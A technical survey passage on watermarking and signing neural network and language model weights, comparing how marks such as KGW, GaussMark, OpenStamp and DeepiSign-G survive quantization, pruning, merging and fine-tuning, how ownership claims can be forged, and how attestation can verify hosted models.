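| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| | Marked from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |

The same kind of calculation gives the false-positive rate. With ten classes, an unrelated model matches each random label with probability of about 1/10. If the owner requires at least 50 matches out of 100, the false-positive rate is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, again assuming the matches are independent.

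Adi and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked networks in four ways, with as many examples and passes through the data as the original training. Marks present from the start of training survived all four, but marks added to a finished network were weaker. On CIFAR-100, many trigger answers disappeared when the attacker replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and retrained the whole network.

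With either scheme, once the owner reveals the matrix or the trigger images in court, anyone who has seen them can train the mark away. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several sets of triggers and revealing a different one each time, or using a zero-knowledge proof that the network's answers match the expected ones. The number of sets is limited because each one uses up some of the network's capacity.

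### Marks carried by a language model's text

Unlike the matrix and trigger marks, which help an owner recognize a network, many newer watermarks for language models help the owner recognize text the network wrote, without any secret prompt. The owner can still investigate a suspect model by collecting its answers and checking them for the mark. But a marked text found online shows only that the released model, or a descendant, probably wrote it, and thousands of people may be running that model legitimately.

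A common method, KGW, uses a secret key and the preceding words to choose a "green" part of the vocabulary for each position, and makes green words slightly more likely. Marked text therefore contains more green words than would occur by chance. A company that runs its own model can add this bias while the model generates text, but users of a downloaded model can skip that step, so the publisher has to train the bias into the weights, for example by distillation from a model that follows the KGW rule.

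GaussMark needs no training. The publisher adds a secret list ε of random numbers, with standard deviation *s*, to some of the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, give its test for a text *x* as

*Z* = (ε · *g*) / (*s*‖*g*‖), where *g* = ∇ log *p*(*x*).

The gradient *g* shows how to change those weights to make the text more probable. Adding ε makes the model more likely to produce texts whose gradients point partly in the direction of ε, so these texts tend to have a high *Z*. For a text written without the mark, *g* is independent of ε, and *Z* follows a standard normal distribution. It exceeds 1.64 in 5% of such texts and 2.33 in 1%.

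The publisher calculates *g* with its own copy of the model and needs only text from the suspect. Casper and colleagues list GaussMark among the marks found by analyzing a model's parameters, which could mislead readers into thinking that the suspect's weights are necessary.

A third method, Unremovable, adds a component to the model's last layer that holds a fixed random preference for each word. Despite its name, it is easy to remove from today's models, because popular architectures have no such component in their last layer and a user can spot it and switch it off.

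*OpenStamp* (2026) avoids this problem by changing weights that are already in the last layer. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, replace the layer's matrix *U* with *U* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* favors one of several secret word lists depending on the meaning of the preceding text. The score is the average, over all *T* words or word pieces, of how much more probable the marked model finds each one than the original does:

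LLR(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ log [ *p*_marked(*x*ₜ | earlier text) / *p*_original(*x*ₜ | earlier text) ].

The publisher must keep the original weights secret, since anyone who had them could subtract *U* and recover Δ*W*. The method is therefore no use for models that are already public. Unlike GaussMark's *Z*, the score has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, so the publisher has to set the threshold from examples.

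### How quantization, merging and fine-tuning affect text marks

Gloaguen and colleagues tested these marks on Llama 2 7B. They marked the model, modified it, and had it continue 100 news-style texts by 200 tokens each. The table gives the share of these texts that the test detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts.

| Change to the marked model | KGW, distilled | GaussMark | Unremovable |
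|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantized to 8 bits (INT8) | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Quantized to 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Half the weights pruned (WANDA) | 100% | 97% | Not tested |
| Merged half and half with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 2,500 steps on math problems, LoRA | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 2,500 steps on math problems, all weights | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| 500 steps on general web text, all weights | 35% | 48% | 24% |
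| 2,500 steps on general web text, all weights | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Quantization and pruning are designed to keep a model's answers the same, so they tend to preserve the watermark, which is part of those answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary text erases the watermark's preference for certain words by teaching the model ordinary word choices. Each test used only 100 texts, so a result near 50% could easily be off by 10 points, but the drop after fine-tuning is far larger than that.

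The merging test is harsher than most real merges because outsiders usually don't have the unwatermarked original to merge with. They are more likely to merge several descendants of the watermarked model, all of which may carry the watermark.

The math results look better than they would in practice because Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on math problems but measured the marks on news-style text. The marks were much weaker in math text. The mark in the hospital's fine-tuned copy would therefore probably fade fastest in medical answers, which make up most of the system's output.

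Bakshi and colleagues found a similar pattern after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on instructions. They used a stricter threshold, with 1% false positives. They detected OpenStamp in 100% of the fine-tuned model's news-style texts but only 70% of its answers to instructions. The corresponding rates were 78% and 30% for GaussMark, and 95% and 9% for distilled KGW. Answers to instructions may also leave less freedom in word choice than news stories do, so fine-tuning might not explain the whole gap.

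Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, tried to make the mark last longer. Their method, OpenMark, trains the language model together with a small network that sets the word preferences, so the detector looks for a pattern the model has actually managed to learn. Training also penalizes weights from which a small change in the wrong direction would erase the mark. They compared it with distilled KGW on LLaMA-3-8B:

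| Change to the marked model | OpenMark, 5% false positives | OpenMark, 1% | KGW, 5% | KGW, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% | 96% | 83% |
| Quantized to 8 bits (INT8) | 93% | 77% | 91% | 73% |
| Quantized to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 94% | 79% | 91% | 74% |
| Half the weights pruned (WANDA) | 96% | 84% | 86% | 66% |
| Merged half and half with the unmarked original | 57% | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| 300 steps on math problems | 70% | 43% | 48% | 20% |
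| 1,500 steps on math problems | 37% | 17% | 23% | 8% |
| 1,500 steps on programming problems | 39% | 17% | 26% | 10% |

OpenMark did better than KGW in every row, but after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning it still missed most texts. The settings differ from those of Gloaguen and colleagues, so the two tables aren't comparable row by row.

At the stricter threshold, quantization can also do more damage than the first table suggests. For OpenMark, 8-bit quantization lowered the detection rate by 6 percentage points at 5% false positives and by 15 points at 1%. *MarkTune* (2025), which describes another text mark stored in the weights, reports that detection fell from 96% to 75% after 8-bit quantization, again at 1% false positives. Pruning a fifth of the weights lowered the rate to 84%, and an even merge lowered it to 58%. Bakshi and colleagues, however, found almost no loss from quantization for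 OpenStamp or GaussMark at the same threshold. The effect evidently varies by method, so a publisher would have to test its own mark on the quantized formats people use.

Casper and colleagues cite Gloaguen and colleagues' results as evidence that quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can make marks undetectable. The results support this for fine-tuning and merging, but much less for quantization and pruning. Casper and colleagues also point out that the field has no standard test for realistic combinations of changes, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning. Many downloaded models have gone through both.

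### One text or many

A low detection rate for single texts matters less when the owner wants to identify a whole model. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, GaussMark's test still flagged 29 of 100 texts, while an unmarked model should average 5. If the texts were independent, an unmarked model would reach 29 flagged texts less than once in 100 trillion tries. The true odds are less extreme, because texts from one model resemble each other and a chance resemblance to the secret pattern would affect many at once. But an owner who can collect hundreds of varied answers may still recognize a model whose individual texts look unmarked.

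This reasoning depends on the false-positive rate being correct for the kind of text the suspect model produces. Xue and colleagues checked this for OpenMark by setting the detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written texts. At that threshold, it wrongly flagged 1.28% of texts from the unmarked version of the model and 0.82% of texts from Qwen3-4B. The team also watermarked three models separately. Each model's detector flagged 91% to 92% of that model's texts and at most 1.3% of the other models' texts, so a publisher could tell its own releases apart.

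### How long other marks last, and what removes them

The evidence for marks read directly from weights is older and narrower. In experiments by Uchida and colleagues, all 256 bits survived both further training on images and pruning that removed 65% of the marked layer's weights. When pruning removed 80%, only two bits were wrong. Uchida and colleagues didn't test quantization, but they expected it to do less damage than pruning. These results come from a small image classifier, so they are weak evidence of how the mark would fare in a language model with billions of weights.

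Writing a second watermark over the first did more harm. In the smallest layer, with 576 numbers in *w*, it flipped 30.9% of the original bits. The remaining 69.1% match would fall below the 75% threshold, although it is still about six standard deviations above chance. In a layer with 2,304 numbers, a second watermark flipped only 0.4%. A larger layer therefore protects the owner much better, with little downside.

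A determined thief can also train the model at length on unmarked data or modify it in several ways in a row. Distillation doesn't carry over a mark in particular weights, but it may carry over a mark in the model's text, because training on marked text is one way publishers embed such marks. These methods take computing power and can make the model worse. When Bakshi and colleagues replaced a model's marked layer with random numbers and retrained the model on 800 million tokens, its perplexity was 352, up from 15 before the replacement.

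More training on marked text seems to make the mark last longer. Gloaguen and colleagues embedded KGW in small GPT-2 models by training them on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on math problems, the watermark was detectable in 91% to 96% of texts, compared with 66% for the usual method. After the same number of steps on general web text, the gain was smaller, with 79% to 84% detected compared with 73%. These results and the durability of trigger marks present from the start suggest that publishers should add a watermark during the main training run. Testing this on a large model is expensive, and the approach can't be applied to models that have already been released.

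### Fragile watermarks

Unlike a robust mark, a fragile one should break in both the hospital's honest copy and the secretly altered one.

Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *DeepiSign-G*, hide a message in the weights in five steps:

1. Put all the weights in one long list, shuffle them with a secret key, and cut the list into blocks of up to 2,048.
2. Apply a Walsh–Hadamard transform to each block. This replaces the weights with the same number of coefficients, each of which is a sum of all the weights in the block with different plus and minus signs, divided by a constant.
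3. Multiply the coefficients by a power of ten and round them to whole numbers.
4. In about 1% of them, chosen with the key, overwrite one of the last four binary digits with a bit of the message.
5. Reverse the transform and put the weights back in their places.

The message can describe the model's maker and training data, and it ends with its own hash. To check a model, the user repeats the first three steps, reads the message and compares its hash with the one at the end. Changing one weight in a block of 2,048 shifts every coefficient in that block, including the 20 or so that contain hidden bits. If a change scrambles all 20 bits, the chance that they are all still correct is about one in a million.

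Abuadbba and colleagues tested the method on five attacks. In one, they retrained a face-recognition network to respond to a hidden trigger. The network's accuracy was 77.84% after they embedded the mark. After a single batch of malicious training, before the network had learned the trigger, 48.9% of the hidden bits were wrong, about the rate expected from random bits. In a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, one batch made 28.2% of the bits wrong, which was also enough to fail the check.

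Retraining is easy to detect because it changes many weights at once, but step 3 can hide smaller changes. For coefficients of around 0.01, the method rounds to seven decimal places. In a full block, a single weight must then change by about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to move a coefficient by half a unit in the last decimal place. The smallest possible change to a 32-bit weight of around 0.01 is about 10⁻⁹, so flipping its last bit would probably go unnoticed. By contrast, flipping a bit in the earlier toy model completely changed the hash.

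The settings also assume 32-bit weights. For weights around 0.01, neighboring 16-bit values are much further apart than the changes that carry the message, so saving the marked weights in 16 bits would destroy the message. A publisher of a 16-bit language model would need coarser settings, which would make the check less sensitive or the changes to the model larger.

*DeepAuth* (Lao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) checks a model by querying it. It creates inputs that lie almost exactly on the border between two classes but far from any natural image, then retrains the network slightly so that the border moves just past some of these inputs and their classes change. A trusted server stores the inputs and the expected answers. Later modifications to the model are likely to move the border again and change some of the answers. Robust trigger marks, by contrast, need inputs that stay far from the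 border.

Each customer can receive a copy of the model with its own pattern of answers. Lao and colleagues made 1,024 copies for each of two image datasets. Embedding succeeded every time for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and at least 99.8% of the time for CIFAR-10. About 2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 predictions changed, but roughly as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Lao and colleagues call the pattern a "signature", although it involves no private or public key. An altered model would pass the check if it still gave the chosen answers, even if its behavior had changed elsewhere.

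### Fragile watermarks compared with file signatures

| | File signature | DeepiSign-G | DeepAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user checks** | Every file in the manifest | The weights | Answers to secret inputs |
| **What the check requires** | A public key | A secret key | The secret inputs and expected answers |
| **Smallest change detected** | One bit | A change too large to disappear in rounding | A change that alters one of the chosen answers |
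| **Who could make a false model pass** | Whoever has the signer's private key | Whoever has the secret key | Whoever knows the inputs and answers |

Abuadbba and colleagues argue that signatures are hard to manage because users can lose them, every model needs a new one, and protecting them may require certification authorities. This is a weak argument for replacing signatures, because a detached signature is a small file next to the weights and keyless signing removes most of the work of managing keys. DeepiSign-G has a harder key problem, because users need the secret key to check a model, and anyone who has it can alter the weights and embed the message again. This makes the mark as unsuitable for a public release as a message authentication code.

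A check inside the weights helps when the original files are gone. If software saves a model in another format without changing any values, the file hashes no longer match, but a fragile mark can still be intact, provided that the checking software restores the weights' original order. The embedded message also stays with the model if someone uploads the weights without the signature and documentation. DeepAuth's approach is useful when the user has no files, as with the API copy. Someone who has both the publisher's files and its signature gains almost nothing from a fragile mark.

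### What model developers report

The review of ten popular model families by Casper and colleagues appeared in the journal TMLR in March 2026. Among organizations that had released a foundation model in 2025, they chose the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of October 15 that year. For each, they read the technical report or model card of its most-downloaded 2025 model family. These families were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5.

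None of the ten reports mentioned watermarks or any other provenance technique, and neither did the reports for a group of popular image and video generators. Six of the ten did describe filtering or choosing training data for safety, and OpenAI had published a separate paper on what happens when someone fine-tunes gpt-oss for harmful purposes.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the models are unmarked, and suggest that effective methods may not be ready. A developer might also keep a watermark secret so that thieves don't look for it, although a well-designed watermark's security should depend only on the secrecy of its key. Whether or not the models are marked, outsiders who find a suspicious copy of one have no documented watermark to test for and would have to ask the developer.

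## Tying a watermark to the owner's signing key

Suppose a company sells the hospital's fine-tuned copy as its own model, and the original publisher finds the publisher's watermark in it. The company can reply that the model also contains the company's watermark, and produce a secret key that seems to prove it. Detecting a watermark shows that a secret pattern fits the weights, but not who put it there or when. Several designs therefore link the watermark to a hash or to the owner's signing key.

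### How to claim someone else's model

The simplest attack adds another watermark. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, tried this against the trigger images of Adi and colleagues. They gave the attacker a watermarked network and 5,000 of its original training images. On CIFAR-10, ten passes of training made the attacker's triggers work 98% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.0%. The owner's triggers still worked 98.2% of the time, so the network supported both ownership claims equally well.

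Li and colleagues found that further training weakened the owner's mark more than the attacker's, although Adi and colleagues had expected the reverse. On three of Li's four tasks, the attacker's triggers still worked about 82% of the time after such training, and the owner's only 57%.

An accuser can also leave the model unchanged and search for a secret matrix that extracts the desired message from its weights. For the four weights in the earlier example, (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.4), the row (1, −1, 1, −1) gives a sum of 1.0 and therefore a 1. Reversing the row's signs gives a 0. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) tried this search against Uchida and colleagues' scheme on image classifiers, and the forged keys matched every bit.

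An accuser can even prepare a false claim before the victim trains the model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. These inputs often fool other models trained for the same task, so an accuser can present them as secret triggers and make independent models seem to be stolen copies. The attack worked against all five ownership schemes tested and against Amazon's Rekognition image service. The accuser needed data similar to the victim's training data, but no access to the victim's model.

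### What hashes, signatures and timestamps add

Requiring the message *b* to be the hash of the secret key *K*, so that *b* = H(*K*), limits what an accuser can choose. The accuser can no longer work backward from the weights to a suitable key, or search for one through small adjustments, because every change to *K* changes *b* unpredictably. The accuser can still try random keys, so the mark has to be long. Anyone who learns *K* can also present it as their own.

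A signature identifies its author, so if the owner derives the watermark from their signature, a thief who discovers the watermark can't claim the signature as their own. But the thief can sign a statement with a different key and embed a watermark derived from that signature.

A trusted timestamp shows which claim came first. Before releasing the model, the owner hashes the secret key together with a name and has an independent service record the date of the hash, called a commitment. The commitment doesn't reveal the key, but the owner can't swap in another key later. According to Liu and colleagues, this defeats anyone who forges a claim after seeing the model. The timestamp doesn't stop their own attack, because the accuser can register the adversarial examples before the victim's model exists. A timestamp also fails if the model leaks early and the thief registers first.

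### Marks that follow from a signature

Li and colleagues let the signature determine the whole watermark of an image classifier:

1. The owner signs a short text containing a name and a date.
2. Hashes of the signature select a 6 × 6 pattern of black and white pixels, its position in the image, and a secret label.
3. The owner trains the network from scratch with two extra rules. An image with the pattern on it must still get its correct label, and an image with the inverted pattern must get the secret label.
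4. A verifier checks the signature with the owner's public key, rebuilds the pattern from it and tests both rules. The claim passes if the network obeys each of them more than 80% of the time.

The pattern uses pixel values of 2,000 and −2,000, while normal values lie between 0 and 1. A network that has learned to ignore such extreme values in one pattern can't easily learn to ignore them in another. Across six tasks, an attacker who tried to add a new mark reduced ordinary accuracy from 87–99% to 11–36%, and the new mark still failed the test. Unmarked networks also failed the test for all 1,000 random marks tried on each task.

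This protection lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 85.6%, and the owner can't add the mark to a finished model. A service that rejects impossible pixel values would block the test.

The link between the watermark and the signature is weaker than the signature itself. On the small MNIST images there are about 2³⁶ × 484 × 10, or 3 × 10¹⁴, combinations of pattern, position and label. Someone who knew the owner's pattern could sign slightly different texts until one produced the same combination. That would take hundreds of trillions of signatures, which is a lot of computation but far easier than forging a signature. The date in the signed text also proves little, because the owner writes it.

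*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of hashes for the trigger images and the owner's signature for their labels. The owner hashes a secret key to get an image of random-looking noise, hashes that image to get the next, and so on up to 100 images. The labels are the digits of the signature, written in base 10 for a classifier with ten classes. An accuser can't use adversarial examples, because altering an image breaks the chain. The owner can reveal the last images first, which keeps the earlier ones secret for later disputes.

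In the experiments, an attack that forged triggers by gradual search succeeded against four older schemes but not against ChainMarks. Transfer learning, in which an attacker starts from a model trained for another task and teaches it the marked model's answers, defeated ChainMarks. Choi and colleagues give the hash of the owner's name as an example of a "digital signature", but anyone can compute that hash, so it isn't one. A real signature would fit the same design.

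The proposed threshold is a more serious problem. Choi and colleagues consider 14 matches out of 100 sufficient on CIFAR-10 and put the chance of guessing that many at about 2 × 10⁻¹². But their network assigned 99.6% of random noise images to a single class, so it would match nearly every label for that class. The calculation assumes that about ten of the 100 labels are for that class. An accuser's own signature produces random labels, and in about 12% of cases at least 14 of them would be for that class, so the false claim would succeed. Requiring 50 matches would make the risk negligible, and the owner could usually meet that threshold on CIFAR-10, where an average of 67 triggers still worked after the attacks.

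*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It hashes ten secret questions together to choose the answer to each one from a list of 256. Two correct answers are enough for a claim, so an accuser could make a false one with ten questions that most models answer with "Sure". The accuser would reword the questions until the hash assigned "Sure" to two of them, which would take about 1,500 attempts.

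### A hashed key that selects the weights

NeuralMark, the method of Yao and colleagues, uses a hash to protect marks that the owner reads directly from the weights:

1. The owner chooses a random secret matrix *K* and computes a 256-bit message *b* = H(*K*).
2. The owner writes *b* over and over along a list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. Repeating this four times leaves about a sixteenth of them.
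3. The owner averages groups of the remaining weights and trains the network until *K* reads *b* from these averages, much as in the scheme of Uchida and colleagues.
4. A verifier checks that *b* is the hash of *K* and that at least 227 of the 256 bits match.

A rival with a different key mostly changes different weights. For example, two rounds of selection might narrow 16 weights to 1, 5, 9 and 13 for the message 1010, and to 3, 6, 11 and 14 for the message 0110.

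In one test on an image classifier, a rival embedded a second mark with 1,000 times the usual emphasis. All of NeuralMark's bits survived, but the mark of Uchida and colleagues fell to a 53.9% match, close to chance. Training ten times as fast lowered NeuralMark's match to 92.2%, still above the threshold, and reduced the network's accuracy by about two percentage points.

The hash has to select the weights as well as supply the message. If the owner could choose the weights freely, so could an accuser, who could then pass the check without any training. The accuser could use a matrix that reads the weights one at a time, compute its hash, and then pick 256 weights that are positive where the hash has a 1 and negative where it has a 0.

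Under NeuralMark's rule, a random forged key has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing. This calculation is better evidence than the forgery experiment, in which Yao and colleagues tried only ten random keys against NeuralMark but attacked the older schemes with a search tailored to them. They also embedded the mark in two versions of the language model GPT-2 with little effect on its text, but the attack results come from image classifiers.

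NeuralMark's message doesn't identify the owner, because anyone can choose a random matrix. The method allows extra text in the hash, so an owner could include a signed statement there, although the experiments left it out.

Some related methods add special layers to a model, which then works well only when those layers receive a secret input called a "passport". Xu, Cui and Chang (2025) explain in *CHIP* that an attacker with a real passport can compute a very different one that also works and yields the same mark. Making the mark a hash of the passport prevents this. CHIP uses a chameleon hash, which lets the holder of a private key find many inputs with the same hash. The owner can therefore give each customer a different passport without changing the mark.

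### Embedding a signature and proving who holds the key

An owner can also embed the signature itself. A judge reads it from the weights and checks it with the owner's public key. Disclosing the signature in court does less harm than disclosing a secret matrix, because nobody can use an old signature to make a new one.

The signature is still not enough to identify the owner. With ECDSA, someone who has read the signature (*r*, *s*) can choose a new message with hash *z*′ and compute a public key that makes the old signature valid for it:

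*Q*′ = *r*⁻¹(*sR* − *z*′*G*), where *R* is a curve point whose x-coordinate is *r*.

Putting *Q*′ into the verification equation gives the point *R*, whose x-coordinate is *r*, as required. But the accuser doesn't know the private key that belongs to *Q*′, so the judge can add a challenge-response test in which the claimant must sign a fresh random number. The accuser would fail this test, as would someone who merely copied the owner's signature and certificate, but a rival who has embedded a signature made with their own key would pass.

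Researchers have embedded signatures in image classifiers such as ResNet-101 and used error correction to recover the signatures exactly after fine-tuning, pruning and the embedding of a second watermark.

*PK-PoMLO* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2026) handles rival ownership claims by adding a public date. The owner signs a message that includes a hash of the model, shortens the signature to 128 bits and embeds them in the model through fine-tuning. The owner also records the full signature and the public key on the Ethereum blockchain. A verifier checks the date of the record, then the signature, then whether the mark in the model matches the expected one. An error threshold of 20% would allow up to 25 wrong bits.

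The prototype marked only a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. It derived the mark from the owner's public key instead of a signature, as the design proposes, so anyone could compute the mark. Fewer than 1% of the mark's bits were wrong, and the network's accuracy stayed at about 96%. Park and colleagues did not test whether the mark survives later fine-tuning or pruning.

At the 20% threshold, about one random key in a trillion produces a close enough mark. Someone who knew the mark and used a computer to try a million keys per second would expect to find a suitable one in about 12 days. The later date on the blockchain would expose their ownership claim, so the timestamp protects the owner here more than the key does.

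In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) leave the weights unchanged and run a signature checker alongside the network. The checker changes the network's answer when an image carries a valid signature. Fine-tuning can't damage the checker, but a distilled copy of the network won't contain it, and a thief who has the model's files could probably remove it.

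### Why a signature over the final weights can't go inside them

Ideally, the publisher would sign the exact weights it releases and hide that signature in them. But embedding the signature changes the weights, and with them the hash that the publisher signed. Signing again produces a new signature, and embedding that one changes the weights again. If *W* stands for the original weights and *W*′ for the marked ones, the publisher needs weights that satisfy

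*W*′ = Embed(*W*, Sign(*sk*, H(*W*′))).

Trial and error is the only known way to solve this. It takes about 2ⁿ attempts for a mark of *n* bits, or roughly a thousand for 10 bits and 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 bits. Publishers can avoid the circular dependency in three ways.

| | Sign an identity text first | Embed first, sign last | Leave the carrier bits out of the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the signature covers** | A name and a date | The finished files | Everything except the bits that hold the signature |
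| **Where the signature is** | In the mark, or kept by the owner | In a separate file | In the carrier bits |
| **After quantization** | The mark can still lead to the owner | The mark can survive, but only an outside record names the owner | The signature check fails |

Li and colleagues start by signing an identity text. Because the text doesn't mention the weights, anyone who learns the signature could embed the same mark in a harmful model and make it look like the owner's work. Park and colleagues include a hash of the model in the signed message, but they create the mark from the signature, so the hash can only be of the unmarked model. To use the hash as evidence, the owner has to keep the unmarked weights and show them to a judge. Nobody else should see them, since comparing the marked and unmarked versions could reveal where the mark is.

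**Embedding first and signing last** keeps the exact files under the signature. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *MeMark*, do this for spiking neural networks, in which each unit adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Each bit of the mark depends on whether a chosen unit is above or below its threshold at a chosen moment, after the network receives a secret input. Once the mark is in place, the owner computes the commitment

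*c* = H(*K*, owner, release, H(*W*′))

and has an outside service record its date before the model comes out.

Riaño and colleagues tested the mark on SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million weights. They made 20 marked versions, each with its own 64-bit key, and counted a key as passing if at least 51 bits matched. All 20 keys passed, even after fine-tuning, 8-bit quantization or the removal of 90% of the weights. None of 30,000 random keys passed. However, someone else could fit a key to a released model and pass too, so the owner needs a key with an earlier date to win a dispute. The mark is so short that even guessing keys at random would take only about a million tries.

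The publisher of the 14 GB model could combine this method with OMS. It would embed the watermark, save the commitment as a small file in the model's folder, and sign the whole folder. The signature can cover the commitment without circularity because the commitment depends on the weight files but not on the manifest. With keyless signing, the transparency log would also supply the date. If the publisher later found a quantized copy under another name, it could reveal *K* to a judge, who would recompute the commitment and look for the mark in the copy. The file signature would have to match only the original release. The weakness is that the mark doesn't identify anyone, so the publisher must keep the original files and the secret key.

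A model file can contain its own signature if the hash leaves out the bits that store the signature, as in PDF documents. A publisher could reserve the last bit of 512 weights, sign everything else, and store a 64-byte signature in the reserved bits. An attacker could change only those bits without altering the hash. But quantization changes the signed part, so the check fails as it does for an ordinary file signature. A robust watermark doesn't fit this approach well either, because training it into the model usually changes many weights, including ones the publisher has already signed.

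### Wrong bits and long signatures

A watermark detector can accept a partial match, but a signature with a single wrong bit is invalid. If each of the 512 bits in a 64-byte signature has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole signature is correct only about 0.6% of the time (0.99⁵¹²).

Error-correcting codes add extra bits that let a reader repair damage. A Reed–Solomon code needs two extra bytes for every wrong byte it corrects, so adding 32 bytes to a 64-byte signature allows the reader to correct up to 16 wrong bytes. With 1% of bits wrong at random, the reader would recover the signature about 99.9% of the time. With 3% wrong, the success rate would fall to about one in seven.

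An experiment in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) spread a 128-bit message about a layer's origin over one layer of a language model, using the error-correcting code BCH(511,447). After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong. But the code can correct only about seven errors, and 3% of 511 bits is about 15. Storing only the 192 bits that a 128-bit message needs would reduce the expected number of errors at that rate to about six, which leaves little margin for random variation.

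Information theory sets a lower limit on the space required. If a fraction *p* of the bits is wrong at random, reliably storing *n* bits takes at least

*N* = *n* / (1 − H₂(*p*)), where H₂(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The table gives this minimum for three of the signature types described earlier. Practical codes need somewhat more.

| Share of bits read wrongly | ECDSA, 64 bytes | ML-DSA-44, 2,420 bytes | SLH-DSA-128s, 7,856 bytes |
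|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 bits | 19,360 bits | 62,848 bits |
| 3% | about 640 | about 24,000 | about 78,000 |
| 10% | about 960 | about 36,500 | about 118,000 |
| 25% | about 2,700 | about 103,000 | about 333,000 |

Park and colleagues found that marks longer than 128 bits noticeably reduced their digit classifier's accuracy, so even the smallest of these signatures would be too long for it. A large language model has room for a far longer mark. But most of the experiments above used marks of 256 bits or fewer, so they provide little evidence about whether a 100,000-bit mark would survive fine-tuning.

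A watermark can hold fewer bits when the owner can only query the model. In a classifier with ten classes, each trigger carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Even without error correction, an ECDSA signature would need at least 155 triggers and an ML-DSA-44 signature more than 5,800.

Owners can avoid most of this by embedding a hash of the signature and keeping the signature itself in a separate file. The hash is 256 bits long even for the largest post-quantum signature. The verifier checks the signature exactly, then hashes it and compares the result with the mark in the model. This comparison can be approximate, since up to 29 of the 256 bits could be wrong and the chance of a random match would still be below 1 in 2¹²⁸. However, the mark alone no longer identifies the owner, because nobody can recover a signature from its hash.

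## Checking a model that runs on someone else's computers

Users of the API copy have no files to hash, so the company can show them the publisher's valid signature while a cheaper model answers their questions. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI services, cites a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers that served four Llama models. At 11 of the 31 endpoints (the addresses that receive queries), the distribution of answers differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Quantization or a software bug can also change a model's answers, so this doesn't prove fraud.

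Users can check whether the running model is the signed one by relying on a protected processor, a mathematical proof or evidence in the model's answers. The first two need the provider's help. Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten hardware and cryptographic defenses against dishonest providers, none of which users could adopt on their own.

### Processors that report what they loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operator's administrators. While the server starts, it hashes each component and adds the result to a running value called a measurement:

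*m* ← H(*m* ‖ H(component))

Any change to a component, or to the order of loading, gives a different final *m*. The processor then signs a report,

σ = Sign(*sk*_chip, *m* ‖ *c* ‖ *pk*_server),

with a private key stored in the chip, and the manufacturer's certificate vouches for that key. The challenge *c* is a fresh random number from the verifier, so the operator can't reuse an old report. Including the server's public key ties the report to one encrypted connection. Without it, a reseller could forward a genuine report from one server and send answers from another.

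The measurement must also cover the weights. If it covers only the serving program, the company can load a different model into an approved program. One solution is a program that loads weights only if they match the publisher's signed manifest.

The company OPAQUE released an open standard based on attestation, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), in September 2026. It lets a publisher hand encrypted weights to another organization and control which servers can decrypt them. The procedure has five steps:

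1. The publisher and a custodian sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements.
2. A server that wants to run the model requests a single-use challenge from the custodian's key broker.
3. The server's main processor, and its GPU if the policy requires it, produce signed evidence that covers the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures and whether anyone has revoked them, and compares the measurement with the manifest.
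5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this server can read it.

The server must renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop serving the model and erase the key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, WCM can also optionally link to OMS to connect the encrypted weights to the publisher's file signature.

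WCM mainly protects publishers from the companies that run their models. The hardware evidence goes to the broker rather than to API users, so a user would have to trust the broker or get a separate report from the server. Encryption adds little when the weights are already public, as in the example, because the company can download them and run them without going through the broker.

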